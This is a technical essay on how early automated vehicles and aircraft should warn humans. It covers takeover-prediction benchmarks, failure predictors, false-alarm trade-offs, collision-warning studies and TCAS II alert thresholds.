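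Counting false alarms per hour is more informative than giving the percentage of decisions that are false alarms. A system that decides every half-second whether to warn makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about seven false alarms an hour.

A tester also needs the distribution of lead times among the events caught, because recall doesn't measure whether the warnings came early enough. Suppose the car correctly warned of 30 events out of 40, 12 of them at least 15 seconds ahead and the other 18 less than 5 seconds ahead. At 130 km/h, a transition demand is due 14.5 seconds before the event, so the car gave enough notice of only 12 of the 40 events. An average lead time wouldn't show how many warnings came too late, and it would leave out the ten events the car missed.

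The share of transition demands that were planned is a cruder measure but easier to collect. A high share means that most demands concerned events known in advance, so the designers could choose the lead time. But the share also rises if the route has many exits, or if the system fails to detect fog and so issues no unplanned demand.

### What the car's recorder can reveal

Under paragraph 8 of the United Nations text, every car with automated lane keeping must have a recorder that logs each transition demand and its cause. The eight possible causes are a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure, and five that start with the driver, who may seem unavailable, leave the seat or unbuckle, press the brake, press the accelerator, or switch on the indicator. A regulator working out the share of planned demands should count only planned and unplanned events.

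Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second, and the software version must be identifiable. The recorder also logs when the system switches off, begins an automatic stop or starts an emergency manoeuvre. A regulator could use these entries to learn how long drivers take to respond, how often nobody responds, and whether a software update changed either figure. An emergency manoeuvre a few seconds after an unplanned demand would suggest that the system detected the event too late. A single takeover time could be wrong by up to two seconds, but an average over thousands would still be useful.

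The rules don't require systems to record the time or distance left to the event. A demand 4 seconds before road works and one 20 seconds before them produce the same record, so a regulator can't work out lead times. The records also don't show whether fog was really there or which events the system missed. For planned events, the distance would be easy to add, because the car already has to work it out to time its demand. Regulators would also need manufacturers to agree on whether road works reported by a data feed count as planned.

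When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries first. A footnote to the rules mentions a capacity of 2,500 entries, meant to correspond to six months of use, so anyone studying trends would have to collect the data regularly. National law governs access to the data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, compares the recorder to an aircraft's black box and describes how its entries help to reconstruct an incident.

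The UN rules of June 2026 also require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after sale, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. A proposed change to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026), would require the recorder to keep camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. If the trigger is a crash at the end of a ten-second response window, the images would begin three seconds after the demand for help, so they wouldn't show the road at the moment of the demand.

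### Detecting a takeover and anticipating one

Researchers have tested prediction on real roads mainly with Level 2 cars, whose drivers can take over whenever they like. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) published 204.9 hours of everyday driving by 173 people in 108 car models in *BATON*. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and the driver and recorded signals such as speed, steering and pedal use. The benchmark, a fixed part of the data for comparing models, contains 162.1 hours from 150 drivers, with 1,793 takeovers. The 20 drivers in the final test do not appear in the training data.

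Wang and colleagues give a model five seconds of data and test how well it estimates whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds. In the detection test, one of two they run, the data include the brake, accelerator and steering signals. Drivers usually touch the pedals or the wheel shortly before the automation switches off, so a model can score well by detecting a takeover that has already begun.

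In the anticipation test, the researchers withhold those signals and end every example of a coming takeover at least one second before the driver's first action. Without that gap, a model could still detect the braking from the change in speed.

| At one false alarm per hour | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in the test | 217 | 92 |
| Caught by the best model | 28% (61 takeovers) | 2% (2 takeovers) |
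| Caught at least 2 s ahead | 24% | 1% |
| Median earliest warning | 3.0 s | 2.25 s |

The test allowed a lead time of at most three seconds, so the detection median doesn't show how early the warnings could have come. A car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres in that time. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a system can warn early enough to hand over to a driver who is looking away.

The test covers about 16 hours of driving, so one false alarm an hour adds up to about 16. At that rate, the best anticipation model gave roughly eight false alarms for each correct warning. Allowing twice as many false alarms raised the best detection result only to 32% and didn't improve anticipation.

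Wang and colleagues tried to improve anticipation by adding video, the driver's posture and up to a minute of earlier driving. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and equals the share of positive examples for random guessing. On anticipation, random guessing scores 0.035, and none of their models scored above 0.070. On detection, random guessing scores 0.12, and their best model scored 0.514.

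The researchers conclude that the recorded signals contain little advance information, and suggest measuring drivers' gaze or physiology. Some of the missing information may also be outside the car. The only road camera faces forward, so a model can't detect a vehicle that comes up alongside and makes the driver take the wheel.

Wang and colleagues also compared their models with a predictor already in use. The setup that produced 96% of the benchmark's transitions used openpilot, a driver assistance program, for steering. Openpilot's driving model estimates the probability that the system will switch off within each of several time periods. They recovered these estimates from the original logs and scored them on the detection test. Openpilot's predictor scored 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for their own model on the same data.

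That gap is large, but it comes from only 30 takeovers on five routes. The researchers had also trained their model specifically for this test, while openpilot's estimates covered the next four seconds rather than three. Only three takeovers were available for testing anticipation, too few to tell whether openpilot's predictor can anticipate takeovers.

### Takeovers that drivers choose

The poor anticipation results do not mean that the cars couldn't foresee their own failures, because the driver acted first in 92.5% of the benchmark's takeovers, and drivers often have reasons that the car can't detect. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some switched the automation off because they were in a hurry or enjoyed driving, and others because the car's behaviour embarrassed them or made a passenger uncomfortable.

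Drivers in the interviews also took over because they expected the system to fail. These are the takeovers a Level 3 designer most needs to study, but the benchmark doesn't separate them from the others. The system itself started only about 11 of the 217 takeovers in the detection test.

Some takeovers are easy to foresee with information that the models lacked. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, describe a larger collection of 16,446 takeovers. They analyzed 6,206, leaving out unclear cases and those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. A Level 3 car that follows a set route would have information about the turn in advance. In 65.6% of the analyzed takeovers in which drivers braked or steered, they had begun before the system switched off, which helps explain why detection is so much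 easier than anticipation.

Wang and Zhou found one warning sign that doesn't depend on the driver's feet or hands. They modelled how people brake as they close in on the car ahead, then used the model to simulate one second of human driving from the assisted car's starting point. A takeover was more likely when the assisted car closed in faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the simulated human would have. This suggests that part of what drivers react to can be measured, although one second is far too little warning for someone who is reading to take over.

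### Predicting the system's own failures

In another approach, introspective failure prediction, researchers train a second model on recordings of a system's past failures to recognise new ones. *Introspective Perception* (2016) tested this on a small drone flying among trees, and the drone flew farther before its pilot had to intervene. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker and colleagues applied the approach to cars. They counted it as a failure when a driving model's steering or speed differed too much from a human driver's, and they trained a second network to predict such failures over a coming period.

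*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written with BMW, has the longest lead time. Kuhn used recordings from six months of test drives around Munich, which included 2,549 disengagements, some automatic and some where the safety driver took over. He took the ten seconds before each disengagement, added an equal number of uneventful ten-second sequences, and trained models to tell the two apart. Camera images worked better than the car's motion or its planned path, and combining all three worked best, with an overall accuracy of 89.1%.

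Kuhn also reviews earlier attempts by Fridman, Michelmore and Huang, each with colleagues.

| Study | What the method predicted | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | Disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot | 5 s | 90% accuracy |
| Michelmore and colleagues | Crashes in a simulator | 3 s | 73% caught |
| Huang and colleagues | Large errors in predicting a car's path | 2 s | 66% caught |
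| Kuhn | Disengagements of BMW test cars | 7 s | Over 86% caught, under 15% false positives |

These figures don't measure the same thing as those from BATON, which look far worse. In Kuhn's data, half of all sequences end in a disengagement, whereas real driving is mostly uneventful. If a car made one decision every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and 15% of them were wrong, the driver would get 54 false alarms an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the car would miss more failures.

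It is also unclear what the BMW models learned. On average, the cars began to slow about six seconds before a disengagement, so in the last few seconds a model could detect trouble that the car was already reacting to. A prediction made seven seconds ahead had to rely on other signals. Sequences that ended in a disengagement were slower overall and contained more left turns, which are harder than right turns on German roads, so the models may have partly learned to recognise difficult junctions. That would be useful in a city but of little help on a motorway, and a map could give the same warning much earlier.

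A monitor might give earlier warning if it uses the driving model's internal signals, the intermediate values the model computes between the camera image and its output. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether these signals help by building monitors for two models, one that maps the lanes around the car and one that plans the car's path. They scored each monitor by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad frame as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%.

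Monitors that used internal signals scored 78% for the lanes and 87% for the path. Monitors that used only outside information, such as the predicted lanes or the car's speed and planned path, scored 83% and 92%. Adding internal signals to that information did not clearly improve the scores. This result weakens the case for internal access, but it concerns errors in the current frame's map or plan, so it provides little evidence of how early a monitor could warn of an event farther along the road.

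*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, in near-collisions, the driving models it studied attended to the critical vehicle too late. A monitor that relies on a model's internal representation of the traffic can't warn about a vehicle before the model has taken it into account, so internal signals may give little extra notice.

### Why it is easier to recognise a limit than to forecast one

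The monitors in the Advani study are examples of run-time monitors, which check a system while it is operating and can reject its output or trigger a fallback. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by what they check:

- whether current conditions are inside the ODD
- whether the input resembles the data used in training
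- whether the particular model can handle this input reliably

A monitor can check the ODD directly when its limits are stated in measurable terms, such as speed, position or visibility. This check is not enough, because a model can also fail inside its ODD. Comparing the input with the training data can catch some of those failures, but only roughly. As Dario and colleagues explain, a model may handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail on an ordinary one. A third kind of monitor targets the errors themselves, which is what a designer wants, but it has to learn from examples which inputs cause them.

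All three can work from the car's current sensor readings. A monitor needs one measurement and one comparison to determine whether visibility has fallen below 200 metres. At 110 km/h, a ten-second forecast concerns road 306 metres ahead, which may be beyond the sensors' range. The system also has to estimate how the fog will change and what other drivers will do, and errors in these estimates grow the further ahead it looks.

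Kuhn's thesis contains examples of both tasks. It cites a network by Amini and colleagues that recognised 97% of images taken at times of day missing from its training data. Kuhn's own method predicted errors in how a model labels the parts of a camera image, but only up to half a second ahead.

A system that monitors only present conditions can still give some notice if its alarm is set to sound before conditions reach the system's limits, but the amount of notice depends on how fast they change. If the system needs 200 metres of visibility and the alarm sounds at 300, fog that cuts visibility by 5 metres per second leaves 20 seconds. At the edge of a dense bank, where visibility might fall by 50 metres per second, the same alarm gives two seconds. The driver would also get a false alarm every time visibility dipped to 250 metres and recovered.

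## Trading earlier warnings against false alarms

Collision warnings, like the fog alarm set at 300 metres, are false more often when they give more notice. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, gives two reasons. Sensors measure distant objects less accurately, so a system that looks further ahead reports more hazards that aren't there. A real hazard also has more time to go away after an earlier warning, before the car reaches it.

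The second problem grows quickly with time. If the car in front starts to speed up at 1 m/s² just after the system makes a constant-speed forecast, it will be 2 metres ahead of its predicted position after two seconds and 50 metres ahead after ten. That can turn a predicted collision into a comfortable gap. Better sensors reduce the first problem but do little about the second, because the driver in front may not have decided to speed up yet.

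### Hits, misses and the threshold

Engineers first developed signal detection theory, which describes this trade-off, for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. A warning before a real event is a hit, no warning before one is a miss, and a warning with no event after it is a false alarm. The system calculates a measure of danger and warns when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, and only better evidence can increase hits while reducing false alarms.

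A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (the recall of the previous section) against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The false alarm rate here is the share of uneventful moments in which the system warns. According to the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves*, a forecast whose curve doesn't rise above the diagonal has no skill.

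An ROC curve shows how well a system detects danger, but not whether anybody avoids it. According to Hansman's MIT lecture *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, that is enough for an engine fire or low oil pressure, but not for traffic, terrain or weather, where the outcome also depends on the vehicle's path and the human's response. James Kuchar, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, developed the system operating characteristic (SOC) curve for these hazards. It covers the sensors, the prediction and the human together.

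Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, explain that the vertical axis is the probability that an alert given now would be successful, meaning that no accident follows. The horizontal axis is the probability that the alert would be unnecessary, meaning that no accident would have happened without it. An alert is both successful and unnecessary if no accident would have happened with or without it.

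If a car is heading for a stationary lorry and the system warns very early, the driver will almost certainly avoid the lorry but would probably have done so anyway, so the point lies at the top right. If the warning comes later, the point moves left because a collision without a warning is more likely, and it starts to drop because the driver has less time to react. Once the collision is unavoidable, both probabilities are zero. The best time to alert is when the point is closest to the top left corner. Below the diagonal, an alert is more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one, for instance by startling the driver into the next lane.

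How soon the curve drops depends on how fast people respond. In Hansman's lecture, a distribution of drivers' response times peaks at 1.07 seconds. On that distribution, a warning one second before the last moment for braking would be early enough for only about a quarter of drivers. Two seconds would be enough for 78%, three for 95% and four for 99%. Warning four seconds ahead instead of three therefore helps few additional drivers and still adds false alarms.

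Times that short apply to people who are already driving. Someone reading the news may need ten seconds or more, so a successful warning has to come much earlier, when forecasts are worse. Letting the driver look away therefore requires extra sensor range and also leads to more false alarms or more misses.

### When a warning is worth giving

A designer who can put rough values on the outcomes can use a simple rule. Let p(t) be the probability of the event, judged t seconds ahead, B(t) the harm that a warning at that moment would prevent if the event is real, and C the cost of a false alarm. The system should warn when

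p(t)B(t) > (1 − p(t))C

or, rearranged, when p(t) exceeds C/(B(t) + C). If a timely warning prevents 99 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, a 1% chance of the event is enough to justify it.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 110 km/h detects an object that may be in its lane or on the hard shoulder. If the object is in the lane and the driver gets no warning, the car will have to stop on the motorway. The table shows a case in which the object looks more and more likely to be in the lane. The values are invented, and harm is in units of C.

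| Time to the object | p | B | Expected benefit, pB | Expected cost, (1 − p)C | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 0.98 | No |
| 12 s | 10% | 40 | 4.0 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 6 s | 40% | 20 | 8.0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 2 s | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | No |

At two seconds the system is nearly certain, but by then a warning is useless.

The rule compares warning now with never warning, so it leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only while the human can still make good use of a later warning. At 12 seconds, warning gains 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1 units. Suppose that in one case in four the object will look 40% likely to be in the lane six seconds later, and that in the other three it will turn out to be on the hard shoulder. Waiting then gains (8.0 − 0.6) / 4 = 1.85 units, so the system should warn at once. If a warning at six seconds still prevented the full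 40 units of harm, waiting would gain 3.85 units and would be better.

At each moment, Winder and Kuchar's method compares the expected value of alerting now with that of deferring the decision, counting the chance to alert later. In their simulated aircraft encounters, it did at least as well as the other alerting rules they tried at avoiding both accidents and unnecessary alerts.

The lane keeping rules do not specify how probable an unplanned event must be before it counts as detected. Designers have to choose that probability, whether or not they state it, and can use C/(B + C) to justify their choice.

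C is hard to value because it includes the driver's wasted effort and the loss of trust, and it varies with the moment. According to Hansman's lecture, airliners suppress some engine alerts during take-off, when a false alarm would be especially harmful. The best threshold is where the slope of the SOC curve equals the harm of an unnecessary alert divided by the harm of a missed hazard. Jones sets that slope at 1, which would be right only if an unnecessary alert did as much harm as a missed hazard.

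### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Dangerous moments are rare, so even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba raised this problem for cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), before collision warnings were common.

Suppose that 1 moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of the dangers and wrongly warns in 1% of the safe moments. In 100,000 moments it produces these results:

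| | Dangerous moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 99 | 999 |
| No warning | 1 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings, or 9%, are true. That share is the positive predictive value. The driver gets about ten false alarms for every real one from a detector that its maker could honestly advertise as 99% accurate. (The best anticipation model in the BATON benchmark had a similar ratio while missing nearly all the takeovers.)

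Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the positive predictive value from 9.0% to about 50%, whereas making the detector catch every danger would raise it only to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms is therefore the better use of a designer's effort.

Requiring a second detector to agree also helps. If the second detector were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, about 91% of the joint warnings would be true, and the pair would still catch 98% of the dangers. But real checks are seldom independent. For example, two consecutive images from one camera can contain the same misleading shadow. Waiting for the later image also leaves the person less time to respond.

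By the decision rule, warnings with a positive predictive value of 9% are still worth giving if each true one prevents more than about ten times the harm a false alarm causes. However, this calculation assumes that repeated false alarms don't make the driver less likely to respond to later warnings.

### How people respond to imperfect warnings

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways a person can use a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system warns, and reliance is taking its silence as a sign that all is well. The distinction came out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people did not make the best use of warnings, whether valid or not.

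False alarms mainly reduce compliance. People who have heard many of them respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses reduce reliance, so people go back to checking for themselves and have less attention for other tasks. But a system that hardly ever misses risks making people trust it too much, which is also what makes Level 2 drivers slow to respond.

Lowering the warning threshold therefore lets drivers trust the system more when it is silent, but less when it warns them. That may be a bad trade for a Level 2 driver, who is supposed to be watching the road anyway. A Level 3 car depends on the driver relying fully on it until it gives a warning, so its designer can tolerate very few missed warnings and has to find some way to keep drivers responding despite the false alarms.

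One way may be to make the reason for a warning visible. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 people in a driving simulator. Of four groups, one had an accurate collision warning system, one had no system, and two had systems that were right in only 5 of 17 warnings. In one of these two groups, the 12 false alarms came at random. In the other, they followed events that could have become dangerous, such as a parked car edging out or a lorry drifting briefly over the line. Half the drivers in each group also had to search lists on a touchscreen.

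Although both flawed systems were right equally often, drivers treated them very differently.

| | Random false alarms | False alarms with a visible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers braked after the false alarm | 35% of the time | 82% of the time |
| Average drop in speed | 0.8 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Trust in the system afterwards, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Drivers with the accurate system rated their trust at 3.3. In later emergencies, drivers who had heard random false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often, about as often as drivers with no system. Drivers whose false alarms had a visible cause braked more often than drivers with the accurate system.

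The 82% partly reflects what was happening on the road, since some drivers brake for a lorry drifting over the line even without a warning. But drivers who got a warning braked more often than the other groups at the same events. That was probably good for their alertness, though on a busy motorway, braking for something harmless is a risk to the traffic behind.

The experiment lasted 27 minutes, so it couldn't show whether drivers would still welcome such warnings after six months. It also had far more false alarms than real cars produce. Lees and Lee cite a road test with 66 drivers in which the system warned about once every 100 miles and gave a false alarm about once every 220. The results do show that positive predictive value alone doesn't predict how people will respond. A transition demand for fog that then clears may reduce trust only slightly if the screen shows that fog was the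 reason and where the report came from.

Reliance did not clearly change, as drivers with a warning system spent no more time on the touchscreen than those without one. Neither the type of system nor trust in its warnings had a measurable effect on how drivers responded to the fastest emergency, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out and left little time to react.

### Early and late collision warnings

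Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is closing in on the vehicle ahead. Its usual trigger is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and 10 m/s faster has a time to collision of three seconds.

Like a transition demand, a collision warning must come early enough for the driver to respond and then carry out the manoeuvre. Jones considers a car approaching a stationary object at 60 mph (97 km/h) that can brake at 0.8 g, or about 8 m/s². If the driver responds in 1.5 seconds, the warning has to come at a time to collision of 3.2 seconds. For a driver who takes six seconds, Jones's formula gives 7.7 seconds. That far ahead, many objects in the car's path will turn out to be harmless, because the road bends, the other vehicle turns off or the driver was going to brake anyway.

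Warnings based on time to collision can miss a dangerously short gap. If two cars travel at the same speed 15 metres apart, the gap isn't closing, so there is no time to collision and no warning. The trigger responds only once the front car has begun to slow. More complex systems therefore calculate whether the driver could still stop, using assumptions about how quickly the driver reacts and how hard both cars brake.

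Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, varied one of those assumptions, how hard the driver would brake. When the assumed braking was gentle, at 0.40 g, the system warned on average 0.15 seconds after the car in front started to brake. When it was hard, at 0.75 g, the system warned after 1.3 seconds. The 120 drivers each faced two emergencies in a simulator, at 35 and 55 mph. Just before each one, the researchers had them count how often the digit four appeared on a display above the mirror. Other traffic made it difficult to steer around the car in front.

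| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average impact speed, counting avoided collisions as zero | 3 km/h | 6 km/h | 17 km/h |

A difference of about 1.2 seconds therefore cut collisions by more than half. The warnings worked by getting drivers to release the accelerator sooner, and they didn't make drivers brake harder. McGehee, Brown and colleagues, in *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior*, found a similar benefit when the car ahead was stationary. Their early and late warnings were based on assumed reaction times only half a second apart, but the early warning led to fewer and less severe crashes than the late one or no warning.

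These experiments measure the benefit of earlier warnings but not the harm from false alarms. In the 2002 study, the warnings included in the results were all true, so drivers had no reason to become sceptical. Some ignored them anyway, and Lee and colleagues feared that repeated nuisance alarms in real cars would lead more drivers to do so. Drivers also crashed in 38% of their first emergencies but only 13% of their second, probably because they had come to expect trouble, which few drivers on a real road do.

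### What happened on real roads

The largest field studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool data. They separate the effect of warning the driver from that of automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself if the driver doesn't. According to Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear-end crashes* (2022), the first study found that cars with forward collision warning alone had 16% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, while cars that also had automatic braking had 49% fewer. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%.

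The 16% is much less than the simulator results suggest. The simulator drivers were all looking away at the worst moment and were new to the system. Drivers on real roads are more varied, many crashes leave too little time for a warning to help, and owners have had months to learn to ignore the sound. The field figures can't separate these causes.

The second study, and the newest large one, is MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the partnership, reports matching 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million crashes. Across all model years, automatic braking again cut rear-end crashes by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023 (MITRE, 2025). Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles fell by only 9%. A pedestrian can step into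 the road with almost no notice, which may explain part of the gap.

Automatic braking does better than warnings partly because it can wait. A driver needs a second or two to look up and understand the road, so the car can act that much later, on better evidence. It also has to wait, because needless hard braking does much more harm than a needless beep. If acting in time prevents 100 units of harm, and a false warning causes 1 unit but unwanted hard braking causes 50, the decision rule justifies a warning at a probability of 1% but braking only at 33%. This difference in harm is also the reason to give a mild alert before a forceful one, as aircraft systems do.

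### Unwanted braking

Cars sometimes brake unnecessarily because a bridge, a metal plate in the road or a vehicle in the next lane can look like an obstacle, and the driver behind may not have time to respond. US regulators have treated this as a possible safety defect. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after complaints that their emergency braking had activated with nothing in the way, and in 2024 it widened the investigation to almost 3 million.

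Rules for new cars are meant to catch faults earlier than recalls and investigations, which come only after drivers have encountered them. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published in the Federal Register, sets out the American standard on emergency braking, FMVSS 127, which requires collision warning and automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins, which also gives NHTSA's estimate that the standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

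According to NHTSA's text of the rule, the standard also tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks trenches in one test and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either. These two scenarios can reveal a crude fault, but they can't establish how often a car will brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. A car that did so once in 50,000 kilometres would almost always pass a short track test, yet a million such cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, would produce 300,000 unwanted activations annually.

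United Nations Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires manufacturers to design the system to keep warnings to a minimum and avoid braking when no collision is imminent, and to demonstrate this to the approval authority. This requirement covers more situations than two track tests, but it leaves the authority to judge how many false activations are too many.

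## Warning in stages in aircraft collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) usually gives an airliner's crew a mild alert first and a forceful one ten to fifteen seconds later. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The United States requires it on airliners with more than 30 seats.

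An introduction to TCAS II by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that the system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft's transponders, which also answer air traffic control radar. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate bearing. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS II issues a traffic advisory. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and the aircraft's symbol changes on a cockpit display. Pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready for an instruction, but under FAA guidance, they should not depart from their clearance because of a traffic advisory alone. If the danger grows, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", but never an instruction to turn. An instrument shows which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid.

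A traffic advisory can come earlier than a resolution advisory because a needless one takes only a few seconds of the crew's attention, whereas a needless resolution advisory can take an airliner away from its assigned altitude and towards other traffic. The earlier warning gives the pilots time to drop other tasks and look at the display, so they can respond faster to a resolution advisory than if it had come without notice. The advance notice that four countries proposed in October 2026 for automated cars would give a driver who is reading a newspaper the same chance to prepare.

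A preparatory alert also helps pilots find the other aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites field trials in which traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective.

### Tau, the time to the closest approach

Distance alone is a poor trigger for an alert. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart will meet in 20 seconds if they are closing at 900 knots, but in 15 minutes if one is overtaking the other at 20 knots. TCAS II therefore uses tau, the approximate time to the closest approach, which for cars is the time to collision:

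tau in seconds = 3,600 × range in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

A second tau, for altitude, divides the vertical gap by the speed at which it is shrinking. An alert requires both to be short, so an aircraft that will pass well above or below doesn't cause one. The thresholds in the FAA's introduction depend on the aircraft's own altitude:

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Range limits for the two advisories | Vertical separation sought |
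|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | 0.30 nmi / none | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.33 / 0.20 nmi | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.48 / 0.35 nmi | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.75 / 0.55 nmi | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 1.00 / 0.80 nmi | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.30 / 1.10 nmi | 600 ft |
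| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.30 / 1.10 nmi | 700 ft |

In slides from 2024, the FAA still gave the warning time for traffic advisories as 20 to 48 seconds, with the longest times at cruising altitude. Longer times at lower altitudes would give more notice but also cause more unnecessary alerts, because aircraft fly closer together near airports.

Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet are flying towards each other at a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The traffic advisory comes 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles (22 km) apart. The resolution advisory comes 13 seconds later, with 35 seconds left, when they are 8.75 nautical miles (16 km) apart.

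The range limits in the table are for aircraft that close slowly. If one airliner drifts towards another at 20 knots, tau doesn't fall to 35 seconds until they are 0.19 nautical miles (about 360 metres) apart. A small turn by either could then cause a collision within seconds. TCAS II therefore uses a modified tau. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, this guarantees a resolution advisory by the time the range has fallen to 1.10 nautical miles, however slow the closing speed. The similar limit on vertical separation in this band is 850 feet for a traffic advisory and 700 feet for a resolution advisory, so two airliners cruising at a normal vertical separation of 1,000 feet can pass without an alert.

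Tau causes false alarms when a pilot is about to do something that the calculation leaves out. For example, an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,750 feet below, the vertical tau is 35 seconds, and both crews may get a resolution advisory although the climb will end in 15 seconds. TCAS II can delay the level aircraft's advisory by up to five seconds to see whether the climbing aircraft levels off. The FAA also encourages pilots to slow their climb over the last 1,000 feet. At 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical tau would not reach 35 seconds until the gap was 875 feet, and the climbing aircraft would level off before getting that close.

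Collision avoidance systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the systems would give so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would lose confidence in them.

### The five-second pilot

The designers of TCAS II assumed that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds of a resolution advisory and accelerates vertically at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the system later strengthens or reverses the advisory, they allowed only two and a half seconds, because the pilot is already flying the manoeuvre. Five seconds is half the time the lane keeping rules give a driver.

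At a quarter of g, reaching 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) takes about three seconds. An aircraft that starts in level flight has therefore moved, t seconds after the advisory,

height in feet = 25 × (t − 6.5)

once t is more than eight seconds. The 6.5 is the pilot's five seconds plus half the time spent accelerating.

In the example at 35,000 feet, the system's target is 600 feet of vertical separation. If both airliners start at the same altitude and only one responds, it needs about 31 of the 35 seconds to reach that target. If both respond, in opposite directions, they need about 19. If only one responds and its pilot takes 12 seconds to react instead of five, it gains only about 540 feet. The margin is smaller at lower altitudes. With 15 seconds' notice at 2,000 feet, one aircraft acting alone gains about 210 feet of the 300-foot target.

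Radar data suggest that pilots often depart from the assumed response. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used recordings covering nine million flight hours in core European airspace to check how aircraft moved after resolution advisories. Their article on the study, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases, pilots either didn't follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction.

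Some of those pilots were just late. The study first measured compliance at about eight seconds, which is when a pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed reaches the required vertical speed. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but pilots still weren't flying almost a third of the advisories correctly.

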